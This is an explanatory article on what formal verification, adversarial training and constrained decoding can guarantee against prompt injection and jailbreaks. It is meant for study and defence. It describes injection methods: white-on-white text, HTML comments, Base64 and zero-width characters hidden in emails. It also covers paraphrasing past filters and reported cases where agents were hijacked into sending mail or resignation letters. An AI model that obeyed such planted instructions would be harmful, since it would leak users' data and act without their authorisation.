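# Formal verification, adversarial training and constrained decoding: what each can guarantee about a language model's behaviour

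## What are the three methods, and what counts as a guarantee?

Formal verification, adversarial training and constrained decoding are three ways to make a language model behave reliably when someone attacks it with text. In formal verification, researchers prove mathematical statements about a program, which here is either the model itself or the software around it. In adversarial training, developers show the model attacks during training and adjust it until those attacks mostly fail. Constrained decoding filters the output as the model produces it, so that certain strings cannot appear.

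The three methods developed largely separately, and their claims of "robustness" are hard to compare. But all three can be judged by the guarantees they provide. A guarantee is a statement that a property holds for every input in a stated set, under stated assumptions, with certainty or with a stated probability.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on short pieces of text called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The developer fixes the vocabulary, the set of all tokens the model can use, before training. In current models it often has 100,000 tokens or more. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The meeting is on" it might give "Tuesday" 0.3 and "Monday" 0.25, with the rest spread thinly over the other tokens. The software then draws one token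 at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer's attention step, the vector at each position takes in a weighted mix of the vectors at its own and earlier positions, and the weighting depends on how well the vectors match. The vector for "it" can therefore take in information about a noun forty words earlier. A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute one score z for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), turns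 the scores into probabilities. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, typically billions of numbers, which normally stay fixed while people use the model.

The softmax formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Rounding aside, a model that samples from its full distribution therefore gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so it is false to claim that the model never writes X. If developers always take the most probable token, or drop unlikely tokens before sampling, some outputs become impossible for a given input, but nobody knows which ones for untried inputs.

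### Agents, tools and a mail assistant

A model alone only produces text. An agent is a model together with a program that lets the text have effects. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. The developer gives the model descriptions of functions, or tools, and the model writes function calls. The surrounding program executes each call and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. AgentDojo is a test environment for such agents, with simulated mail, banking, travel and chat applications, and some of its tasks take a chain of up to 18 calls. Commercial agents can have a wider reach. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the agent in the Atlas browser views web pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser.

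Suppose a mail assistant of this kind has three tools: it can read a message, archive a message, and send a given text to a given address. Its owner has 50 contacts. One morning the owner asks for a summary of the new mail, which includes what looks like a supplier's invoice. Below the visible text, the message contains another paragraph in white letters on a white background, with instructions to send the latest contract to an address outside the contact list and then archive the invoice. The owner wouldn't see this paragraph, but the model receives it as tokens, just like the visible text.

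Messages much like this one are already in circulation. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which one email carried both a lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. The attackers commonly hid these instructions using HTML comments, text made invisible by styling, Base64 encoding and zero-width characters. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the summarising AI to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was, so the report shows that attackers try this but gives little evidence of how often it works. OpenAI has shown, at least in its own demonstration, that it can work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT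 Atlas*, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and the agent, which was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a language model reads as data, such as an email or web page, makes it act against its user's or operator's instructions. In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the directions and output something else, and it did. Willison (2022) proposed the name the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them.

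In these early cases the attacker typed straight into the application. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text where the model is likely to retrieve it, without touching the victim's system. The invoice in the mail assistant's inbox is an example. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could steer the Bing chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser. They also pointed out that an assistant that can both read and send email could pass the attacker's message on to other people, as a computer worm does.

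The remedy for SQL injection is not available for prompt injection. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database its command and the user's data separately, so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the operator's instructions, the owner's request and the invoice as one sequence of tokens, and applies the same arithmetic to all of them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. Developers do put markers around each party's text and train models to give some parties priority, but the markers are tokens too. In 2026 Willison summarised research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and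 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which he interpreted as showing that models cannot tell their own privileged text from untrusted text wrapped in such markers.

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user makes the model produce what its developer forbade, such as instructions for a weapon. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attacker works against: the model designer's in a jailbreak, the user's in an injection. A jailbreak therefore usually produces content that is dangerous to the public, while an injection tends to hurt a particular person, for instance by leaking their files or sending unauthorised email from their account. The literature uses the terms loosely. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and the US standards institute NIST does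 not draw the line where he does. It classes jailbreaking under direct prompting attacks, a term it mostly uses interchangeably with direct prompt injection, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026). A paper with "prompt injection" in its title may therefore be largely about jailbreaks.

### Where each method acts

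In adversarial training, the developer collects or generates attacks, runs the model on them, and adjusts its weights to make the wanted response more probable and the response the attacker wants less probable. The model's response to a new attack then depends on how well this training generalises. For the mail assistant, the aim would be to make the model summarise the invoice without acting on the paragraph hidden in it.

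Constrained decoding changes the token probabilities before sampling and leaves the model's weights unchanged. At each step, a grammar mask sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to exactly zero, and the software samples from the rest. The softmax formula alone never produces an exact zero. In the mail assistant, constrained decoding would be meant to ensure that every tool call is well formed and every recipient is one of the 50 contacts, so that the outside address could not appear in a send call.

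Verification produces a statement about the system and a proof of that statement, and it need not change the system. Some proofs concern the weights and show, for example, that the network's scores stay within certain limits for every input in a given set. Others concern the surrounding program and show, for example, that it executes no send call before some check has passed. For the mail assistant, verification would try to prove that no text in an incoming message can affect which mail the assistant sends, or to whom.

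A developer can combine the three methods by training a model against injections, masking its tool calls and proving properties of the program that executes them. David C recommends relying mainly on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, which would favour the program and the mask over the training. Training still matters for any requirement that a rule on tool calls cannot express, such as that the summary of the invoice be honest.

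### What the attacker may do

A claim about a defence means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, what they can control and how much computing power they have. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker with scores can only submit inputs and see the output probabilities. The most restricted attacker sees only the finished text. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has a large amount of computing power at every level, because a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors is not secure in the cryptographic sense.

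An attacker who works by email may see even less than that. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest against a simulated mail assistant very like the one above, with a tool for sending mail and a planted message in the inbox. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. They could not see what the assistant wrote and did not know its system prompt or the tool's exact name, but they knew which defences were running and how these worked. After each attempt they learned which steps towards a successful attack it had achieved, and there was no penalty for failure. This feedback is generous to the attacker, though someone with their own copy of the product could get much of it by testing attacks on that copy.

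In a reasonable threat model for the mail assistant, the attacker controls the entire text of one incoming message, knows everything about the assistant's design and defences, and can do as many practice runs as they can afford. The attacker cannot change the weights, the surrounding program, the contact list or the owner's request.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee consists of a property, a set of inputs, a list of assumptions and a degree of certainty. The claim "The assistant is safe against malicious email" does not properly specify any of them. "The assistant sends no mail to an address outside the contact list" is a property, because anyone with a log of the sent mail can check it. The set of inputs might be every text that a message can contain, or only the variants of one particular message that differ in up to three words, and a proof for the smaller set does not cover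 the larger one. The assumptions usually include the threat model and more mundane conditions, such as the program running as written. Writing down the property is the hardest step when the property is "the assistant was not injected", because that depends on what the owner wanted.

A proof over all inputs might read: "For every text that an incoming message can contain, provided that the program runs as written and the contact list is intact, the assistant sends no mail to an address outside the list." This statement is fully certain, and nobody has to guess what attackers will write, because it covers every possible message. Cryptographers similarly define security over all possible attackers within some limit on computing power, as Nasr and colleagues point out. Harm is still possible if an assumption is false or the property is too narrow. For example, the property above allows the assistant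 to send a confidential contract to the wrong person on the list.

A statistical bound might state, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages from the same source as the test messages make the assistant send mail its owner did not ask for. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 2,995, that chance is just under 5%, so about 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim. The bound applies to messages from that source on average and doesn't guarantee that any particular message is safe. It also assumes that future messages come from the same source as the test messages, and an attacker has good reason to break that assumption by finding one wording that works and sending it to everybody. Some defences avoid this problem by adding their own randomness. The probability then comes from that randomness rather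 than from the choice of messages, so the bound can hold for every input.

A measured attack success rate might be reported as "Of 1,000 attack messages that the testers wrote, 20 made the assistant send mail." This records what happened in the test and is not by itself a guarantee. Debenedetti and colleagues define the rate as the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Each of their 629 cases pairs something the user wants with something the attacker wants. The result depends heavily on who wrote the attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, let through fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks but 32% of those from the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran. Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although the rates originally reported for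 the majority were near zero.

How attacks are counted also matters. The contest produced 208,095 distinct prompts, of which about 3,000, or 1.4%, triggered the tool and evaded the defences. Although that share sounds low, an attacker needs only one successful prompt. Anthropic's figures for its browser agent also depend on the method of counting. VentureBeat distinguishes the share of single attempts that succeed from the share of test environments in which at least one attempt succeeds, and calls the second the harder test. Attackers hijacked the agent on Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of single attempts without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them.

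OpenAI wrote in December 2025, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but results have continued to improve. Some months later, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against browser agents on Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. The browser result is an improvement over earlier models. But even if the 129 scenarios were independent random draws from all the attacks the agent will face, zero successes would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 2.3%. The scenarios were also chosen by testers, and attackers can use attacks that the testers didn't include.

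## What would a proof against prompt injection have to state?

A proof would also cover the attacks that testers leave out. To write one, a developer needs a specification, which states exactly what property the system must satisfy, and a description of the inputs it must hold for. Both fit on one line for a program that adds two whole numbers, but they are hard to write for a mail assistant, because whether a message is an attack depends on what it means and what the owner wanted, and nobody has a mathematical definition of either.

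### Four test messages

A usable specification has to rule out attacks and still let the assistant do its work. The four messages below test both requirements. A person who knew the facts would handle each one easily.

| | What the owner asked | What the message contains | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's request | "Answer the routine requests in today's mail" | Ben, a colleague, asks for Monday's agenda | Send Ben the agenda |
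| The policy notice | "Summarise today's mail" | A courteous notice explains that, under a new company policy, every contract must also go to an outside auditor. No such policy exists | Write the summary and send nothing |
| The false time | "Tell the team when Thursday's meeting starts" | A message states that the meeting has moved from 3 pm to 5 pm, which is untrue | Tell the team 3 pm |
| Anna's mail | "Do what Anna's mail asks" | Anna asks for the draft budget to go to Ben | Send Ben the draft budget |

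Unlike the hidden paragraph in the supplier's invoice, the two hostile messages contain no order to the assistant. The policy notice describes a rule, and the other message states a false time. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) classifies attacks without explicit instructions as data injection. For example, an agent that searches the web for an installation guide may treat the guide's text as its next instructions, because the user wanted the software installed.

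### Noninterference

Write q for the owner's request, d for the text of the incoming message and A(q, d) for the tool calls that the assistant makes. Noninterference is the property that changing the untrusted input leaves a protected output unchanged. If the message is the untrusted input and the tool calls are the protected output, the specification reads:

For every request q and all messages d and d′, A(q, d) = A(q, d′).

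Because the software samples tokens at random, a fair comparison must use the same random draws in both runs. This specification is attractive because nobody has to define an attack: a guarantee that no message can change the tool calls also covers malicious messages. However, nobody can detect a violation from a single log of sent mail, because the property compares two runs.

Noninterference only partly protects against the policy notice. The owner asked only for a summary, so the assistant can satisfy the specification by sending nothing, whatever the mail contains, which keeps the contracts from being sent out. But the summary has to depend on the mail, so the specification must leave it unprotected. The false policy can then reach the owner through the summary, and the owner may act on it. The fake payment action that Barracuda found in an invoice email worked in a similar way.

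Noninterference prevents the assistant from handling the other three messages properly. It may send Ben the agenda only if it would also have sent it had he written about the weather. It cannot follow Anna's instructions or tell the team about a change of time, whether the change is real or false. An assistant that never sends anything satisfies the specification, so a developer would have to check separately that the product is still useful.

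A language model on its own cannot satisfy noninterference either, because it computes each next token from trusted and untrusted text alike, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* states that every input can influence the output to some extent, and that measuring how much usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not give. A proof therefore has to rely on a program that keeps the untrusted text away from whatever chooses the tool calls.

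The same property has a version for secrets, in which nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows that this version is also stricter than users want. For example, a calendar assistant that answers anyone's meeting request with the user's availability breaks noninterference, even though the user intends the disclosure. The classical fix is declassification, in which a policy lists what the system may release. Somebody must write that policy for each task, and Dongol objects that it describes what the agent may release, not what more an injection makes it release. He instead proposes relative security, which compares the agent with one that never obeys untrusted text.

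### No action the owner did not authorise

Most people who complain of prompt injection have in mind something closer to a second specification, that the assistant takes no action its owner did not authorise. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that the field lacks an adequate definition of a secure agent and propose four properties that together should supply one. Their version of authorisation, Instruction Integrity, requires that every action trace back causally to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user delegates to outside content, for instance by saying "follow this recipe", the actions it calls for count as authorised within the delegated scope.

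This gives the right answer for Anna's mail and for the policy notice, since a request for a summary doesn't authorise the assistant to send anything. But if Anna's mail had asked for all the owner's contracts to go to a stranger, the words "do what Anna's mail asks" would cover that too, and the owner would be horrified. Nobody has defined exactly what counts as a "routine request" either. A proof needs a yes or no for every action the assistant could take, and the owner's one sentence provides that answer for only a few of them.

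A developer could have the owner approve each message before it is sent, but would still need to define exactly what an approval permits. Dongol analyses an agent in which one approval permits the next send call, whatever that call contains. An injected call that arrives between the approval and the planned reply can use the approval to send private data, and the approved reply is then never sent. This attack fails if the approval covers only the exact text and recipient, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched the approved reply.

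A formal language can make delegation explicit. *The LLMbda Calculus*, a 2026 paper on a small programming language for agents, has an operation called "endorse" that marks untrusted data as trusted. The paper proves that a plan without this operation must comply with the policy even if an attacker fully controls the model that wrote the plan, provided the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. A plan that endorses untrusted data can carry it past those checks, as happened in both attacks that succeeded in the paper's experiments. The assistant would need to use this operation to follow the instructions in Anna's mail.

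Simple rules about recipients only approximate authorisation. In the banking part of the AgentDojo test environment, one bill also tells the agent to pay the attacker a fixed sum. A rule against paying unlisted accounts stops this, but as *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) points out, it does not stop an injection that makes the agent pay a listed biller a second time. The mail assistant's contact list has the same weakness. Conversely, an unauthorised action may do no damage. If an attacker's email makes Dongol's calendar assistant reveal the user's availability without a genuine meeting request, the action is unauthorised, but the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting.

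The false time passes this specification altogether. The owner did ask the assistant to write to the team, and it wrote to the team. For such cases Qu and colleagues add Judgment Integrity. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on request q after reading data d, and let δ be text that an attacker adds to d. The requirement is

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every task-irrelevant δ,

where δ is task-irrelevant if it does not change the answer that a correct reasoner would give. Their example is a paper that describes itself as widely regarded as the best work in its field. The boast does not alter the paper's contribution, so it should not alter an automated reviewer's score.

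The definition works for the boast because the reviewer can in principle ignore it and judge the paper. It works less well for the meeting, because "The meeting has moved to 5 pm" may be true one week and false the next. The assistant should pass the message on when it is true and ignore it when it is false, but it cannot tell which is which if the text is identical both times and it has no other source. No specification that refers only to the text can fix this. Even where the facts are available, somebody has to specify what a correct reasoner would conclude, which for most mail is as hard as building the assistant. Qu and colleagues found no existing defence that covers all four of their properties.

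### No harmful output

A third specification, "the assistant produces no harmful output", avoids the question of who authorised what. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider it for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts, so a formal version would need a very detailed model of the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Harm is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

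For all four test messages, whether the assistant's response is harmful depends on more than its words. "The meeting starts at 5 pm" is useful if true, but if it is false, the team will miss the meeting. Sending contracts to an outside auditor is routine if the company has engaged one, but otherwise it is a leak. Even letting Ben have the agenda and the draft budget is harmless only if he is not about to join a competitor.

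In practice, developers use a measurable proxy for harm, such as a classifier's score or a list of confidential phrases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy may match human judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once it becomes a target for optimisation, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Attackers optimise against the proxy by looking for harmful outputs that it allows. For example, if the assistant refuses to send any sentence copied from a contract, an attacker can ask for a paraphrase.

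### Which inputs must the proof cover?

Even with a settled specification, the proof must cover every message in a set. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, the length of an ordinary sentence. Ten billion computers each checking a trillion strings per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^39 of them. Leaving out the gibberish, which is most of the strings, hardly helps. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, a 300-token email would still have 10^300 possible versions.

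Mathematicians get around this by reasoning about a whole set at once. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n because it equals n(n + 1), and one of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even. Proofs about networks and programs also cover whole sets, and they need a set with a short, exact description. For images, researchers often use all pictures in which each pixel's brightness is within a small distance of its value in a given picture. A verifier can use those limits on the pixels to work out limits on the network's output.

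Some sets of texts can also be described briefly, such as all strings of up to 1,000 tokens, or all versions of a given message with at most three words replaced by listed synonyms. If the message has 100 words and each has five synonyms, the second set has about 20 million members. That is a lot to test, but it is a tiny fraction of what an attacker could write.

The developer would like to describe the set of all texts that mean "send the contract to this address", but no known mathematical set contains exactly those texts. An attacker can make the request in Portuguese, in Base64 or as a notice about company policy. David C warns against filters that block known phrases because an attack can be rephrased in infinitely many ways. Similar spelling is also a poor guide to similar meaning. "Do not send the contract" and "do now send the contract" differ by one letter, while a Portuguese version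 shares hardly a word with either. A developer could instead use the set of all texts whose vectors in some network lie close together. That set would track meaning better, but it would reproduce the network's mistakes. The meaning of some texts also depends on who receives them. For example, "Yes, go ahead" is an instruction only to someone who has just asked a question.

The developer can avoid describing meanings by proving the property for all strings. Such a proof covers every possible attack, but it also covers Anna's mail and Ben's request. The specification must then distinguish legitimate messages from hostile ones, which none of the three candidates did.

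### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Parameterised queries, the remedy for SQL injection, give a guarantee that holds for every string. The programmer writes a command with a gap in it, such as "find the invoices whose supplier is ?". The database works out the command's structure before putting the visitor's text in the gap. Whatever the text, that structure stays the same, and the text affects only which invoices match. This amounts to noninterference, where the protected output is the command's structure, and it requires no definition of a malicious string.

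A language model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, so it has no such structure to fix in advance. David C therefore prefers to call it an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a highly privileged program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair the classical kind, but he thinks they can only limit the damage from a language model. This is an engineer's judgement rather than a proven result, though some researchers have tried to prove such limits.

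A separate channel for data would not settle the specification. A web shop's database should never execute what a visitor types into the address field, but the mail assistant's owner sometimes wants it to follow instructions in a message. An assistant that could never treat mail as instructions would refuse Anna's request, and it would still pass on the false time, since that message contains no instruction to block.

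David C also reports a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. After reading a stranger's message, the mail assistant could do only what the stranger may do, which excludes sending the owner's contracts anywhere. A program can enforce this rule without judging whether the message is an attack. However, the assistant loses some functionality. For example, Ben would get the agenda only if he already had the right to fetch it himself.

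### Guaranteed safe AI

The false time showed that some specifications have to refer to facts outside the text. Dalrymple and colleagues build this into a general proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a quantitative bound showing that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

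Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For example, it could show that the assistant sends the team a message containing "3 pm". Proving an outcome, such as the team arriving on time, requires a model of the meeting, the team and whether incoming mail is accurate.

The proposal grades specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, such as the mail assistant's contact-list rule. A level 7 specification encodes everything humans might want in every context. If a second language model judges each tool call by the sentence "take no unauthorised action", the specification is only at level 2, because a black-box system interprets it.

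World models will contain errors, and the paper gives a bound that accounts for them in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For an assistant whose world model is wrong about one message in a thousand, the bound after 1,000 messages is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The true probability may be much higher, since not every error leads to a failure, but the proof guarantees only the lower figure.

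Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that the programme can deliver strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world itself. Engineers used a formal tool to check the Perseverance Mars lander's software for internal bugs, but nobody proved that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. He also objects that the necessary models would be too complex and the data to initialise them unavailable. He is especially sceptical about chatbots. A developer cannot tell whose minds to model, because a reply may end up in a political speech or in an email to anyone, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Finally,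 a user who receives a proof about an online chatbot cannot tell whether it describes the system that is answering.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model need not be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution. To guarantee that a virus will not infect humans, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but anything it passed would be safe in that respect. Ammann adds that a guarantee may be a bound on the probability of failure rather than a promise of certainty, which is consistent with the definition in the original paper. In the case of the chatbot on the internet, cryptographic authentication could tie a proof to a particular system, though users would still have to trust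 the hardware.

The two also disagree about how much AI itself will help. Dickson accepts that it will make theorem proving easier but expects it to help much less with models and specifications, which he considers the main difficulty. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find counterexamples to proposed specifications, with people auditing the results. Such an assistant could show the mail assistant's owner a hundred borderline messages and ask what should happen to each. This would certainly improve the specification, but the owner would still have to decide how each message should be handled.

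The dispute over open-ended language is narrower than it looks. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety there "seems intractable". She recommends it for systems that are scientifically well understood, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

Her argument about caution does apply to the program around a language model. A developer can assume that an incoming message may be any string and that the model may respond with any tool call. If the program refuses every send call whose recipient is not on the contact list, no mail goes to an address not on the list, even if an attacker fully controls the model. The proof then concerns ordinary code rather than billions of weights. Like the virus test, the rule also blocks some things the owner would want, such as a first reply to a new customer.

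## What can be proved about the neural network itself?

The contact-list proof holds whatever the model does, but it does not cover outputs that the surrounding program cannot check, such as the summary of the invoice. To guarantee anything about those, a developer has to prove statements about the weights. This is possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function built from additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear functions, and researchers do it routinely for small networks.

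### The verification problem

Write f for the network, X for a set of inputs and ψ for a property of the output. The verifier has to decide whether

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

In practice, verifiers look for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ fails (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If they can show none exists, they have proved the property. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

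Suppose the mail assistant's developer adds a small filter network. It reads a list of numbers describing an incoming message and computes one score for "harmless" and one for "hostile". The assistant receives the message only if the "harmless" score is higher. For classifiers like this, researchers mostly study local robustness. A network is locally robust at a correctly classified input x₀ if it assigns the same class to every input within a distance ε of x₀. Distance usually means the largest change in any single number, so each number may move up or down by at most ε. Researchers call this set of inputs a ball, although it is shaped like a box. For a photograph with ε = 1/255, each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most one step. Nobody would notice the difference, so hardly anyone would dispute that the class should stay the same.

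Most of the networks that researchers verify use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron in a layer adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and applies ReLU to the sum. If the sign of every sum were known, the whole network would reduce to a linear function, which is easy to check. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. ACAS Xu, a well-studied set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, has only 300 neurons per network, but that allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

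There is probably no shortcut that always works. In their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks by translating a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". In a simple version of the translation, the network's inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 that stand for false and true. The neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) gives 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Other neurons compute x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input, which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. An input that makes all these values zero solves the puzzle, so a fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

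This result is about the worst case, and many particular networks are easy to verify. But a complete verifier may need exponential time, so developers have to choose between accepting that and building an incomplete one, which can be fast but will sometimes return "unknown". According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the best verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness and keep soundness.

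### Bounding a small network by hand

The dominant technique is bound propagation, in which the verifier computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed for any input in X. The simplest version uses intervals. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂,

so both y₁ and y₂ lie in [−2, 2]. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic concludes that the sum lies in [−4, 4]. But y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. The interval is twice as wide as it should be because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. In fact y₁ can reach 2 only if x₂ = 1, and y₂ can reach 2 only if x₂ = −1.

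The wide interval is still sound, since it contains every value the sum can take, but it proves less. For example, the property "the sum never exceeds 3" is true, but the verifier would have to return "unknown".

CROWN, a method that underlies several leading verifiers, avoids this loss by expressing its limits as linear functions of the original inputs. In the example it would find 2x₁ and give the exact answer. ReLU is not linear, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If a neuron's sum y lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

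λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1. A neuron whose sum never changes sign needs no approximation.

To see what this costs, let the network apply ReLU before adding, so that its output is z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). The true range of z is 0 to 2. Intervals put each term between 0 and 2, so they allow z to reach 4. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is (y + 2)/2, which gives

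z ≤ (y₁ + 2)/2 + (y₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This is better than 4 but still too high by 1. The lower limit depends on the slope λ. With λ = 1 for both neurons, z ≥ y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. With λ = 0, z ≥ 0, which is exact. The right choice is obvious here, but in a large network the best slope for each neuron depends on the slopes of all the others. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore adjusts all the slopes together, step by step, to make the final limits as tight as possible.

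Now suppose the property is z ≤ 2.5. The property holds, but a limit of 3 is too loose to prove it. Branch-and-bound proves it by splitting the problem into cases. If y₁ is negative, its ReLU gives zero and z ≤ (y₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 2. If y₁ is zero or more, the limit is still 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of y₂. If y₂ is negative, z = y₁ ≤ 2, and otherwise z = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2. Since z is at most 2 in all three cases, the property is proved.

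Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks, but it may take exponential time because every split can double the number of cases. β-CROWN, a further refinement, builds the condition of each case into the computation of the linear limits, so a graphics processor can work through thousands of cases at once. Other verifiers replace the pairs of lines with zonotopes, shapes that also track which values depend on the same inputs.

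### Why the bounds loosen with depth

The factor of two in the interval example is harmless by itself. But suppose a network applies the same step, (x₁, x₂) → (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), twenty times in a row. Every two steps double the true values, so after twenty steps they lie between −1,024 and 1,024. The computed intervals double at every step and end at ±1,048,576, about a thousand times too wide.

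Linear bounds would give the right answer for this network, because it has no ReLU between the steps. In a real network, every neuron whose sign is uncertain leaves a gap between its two lines, and the weights of later layers can magnify that gap. Wider limits in one layer also make more neurons uncertain in the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured part of this effect on small digit classifiers by replacing some of the linear bounds inside the network with interval bounds. The final lower limits hardly changed for the shallowest network (256×2), but they changed by about 5.6 for one with twice as many layers and by 792 for one with three times as many.

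A network's number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also computed bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion weights, far more than most networks that verifiers handle. Almost all of its weights connect 4,096 inputs to a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, so approximation errors can arise in only one layer of ReLUs. The main obstacle was memory, as the computation needed about 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or 13.5 on each of two. The test measured memory use, so it does not show that the bounds were tight enough to prove anything useful. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small has only 124 million weights, but they are spread over twelve blocks, each with its own attention step.

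Depth alone does not make verification impossible. The same researchers completed a proof for an image classifier with 19 convolutional layers by dividing the weights between processors differently. That network has only a few million weights, and the proof covers small changes to one picture.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

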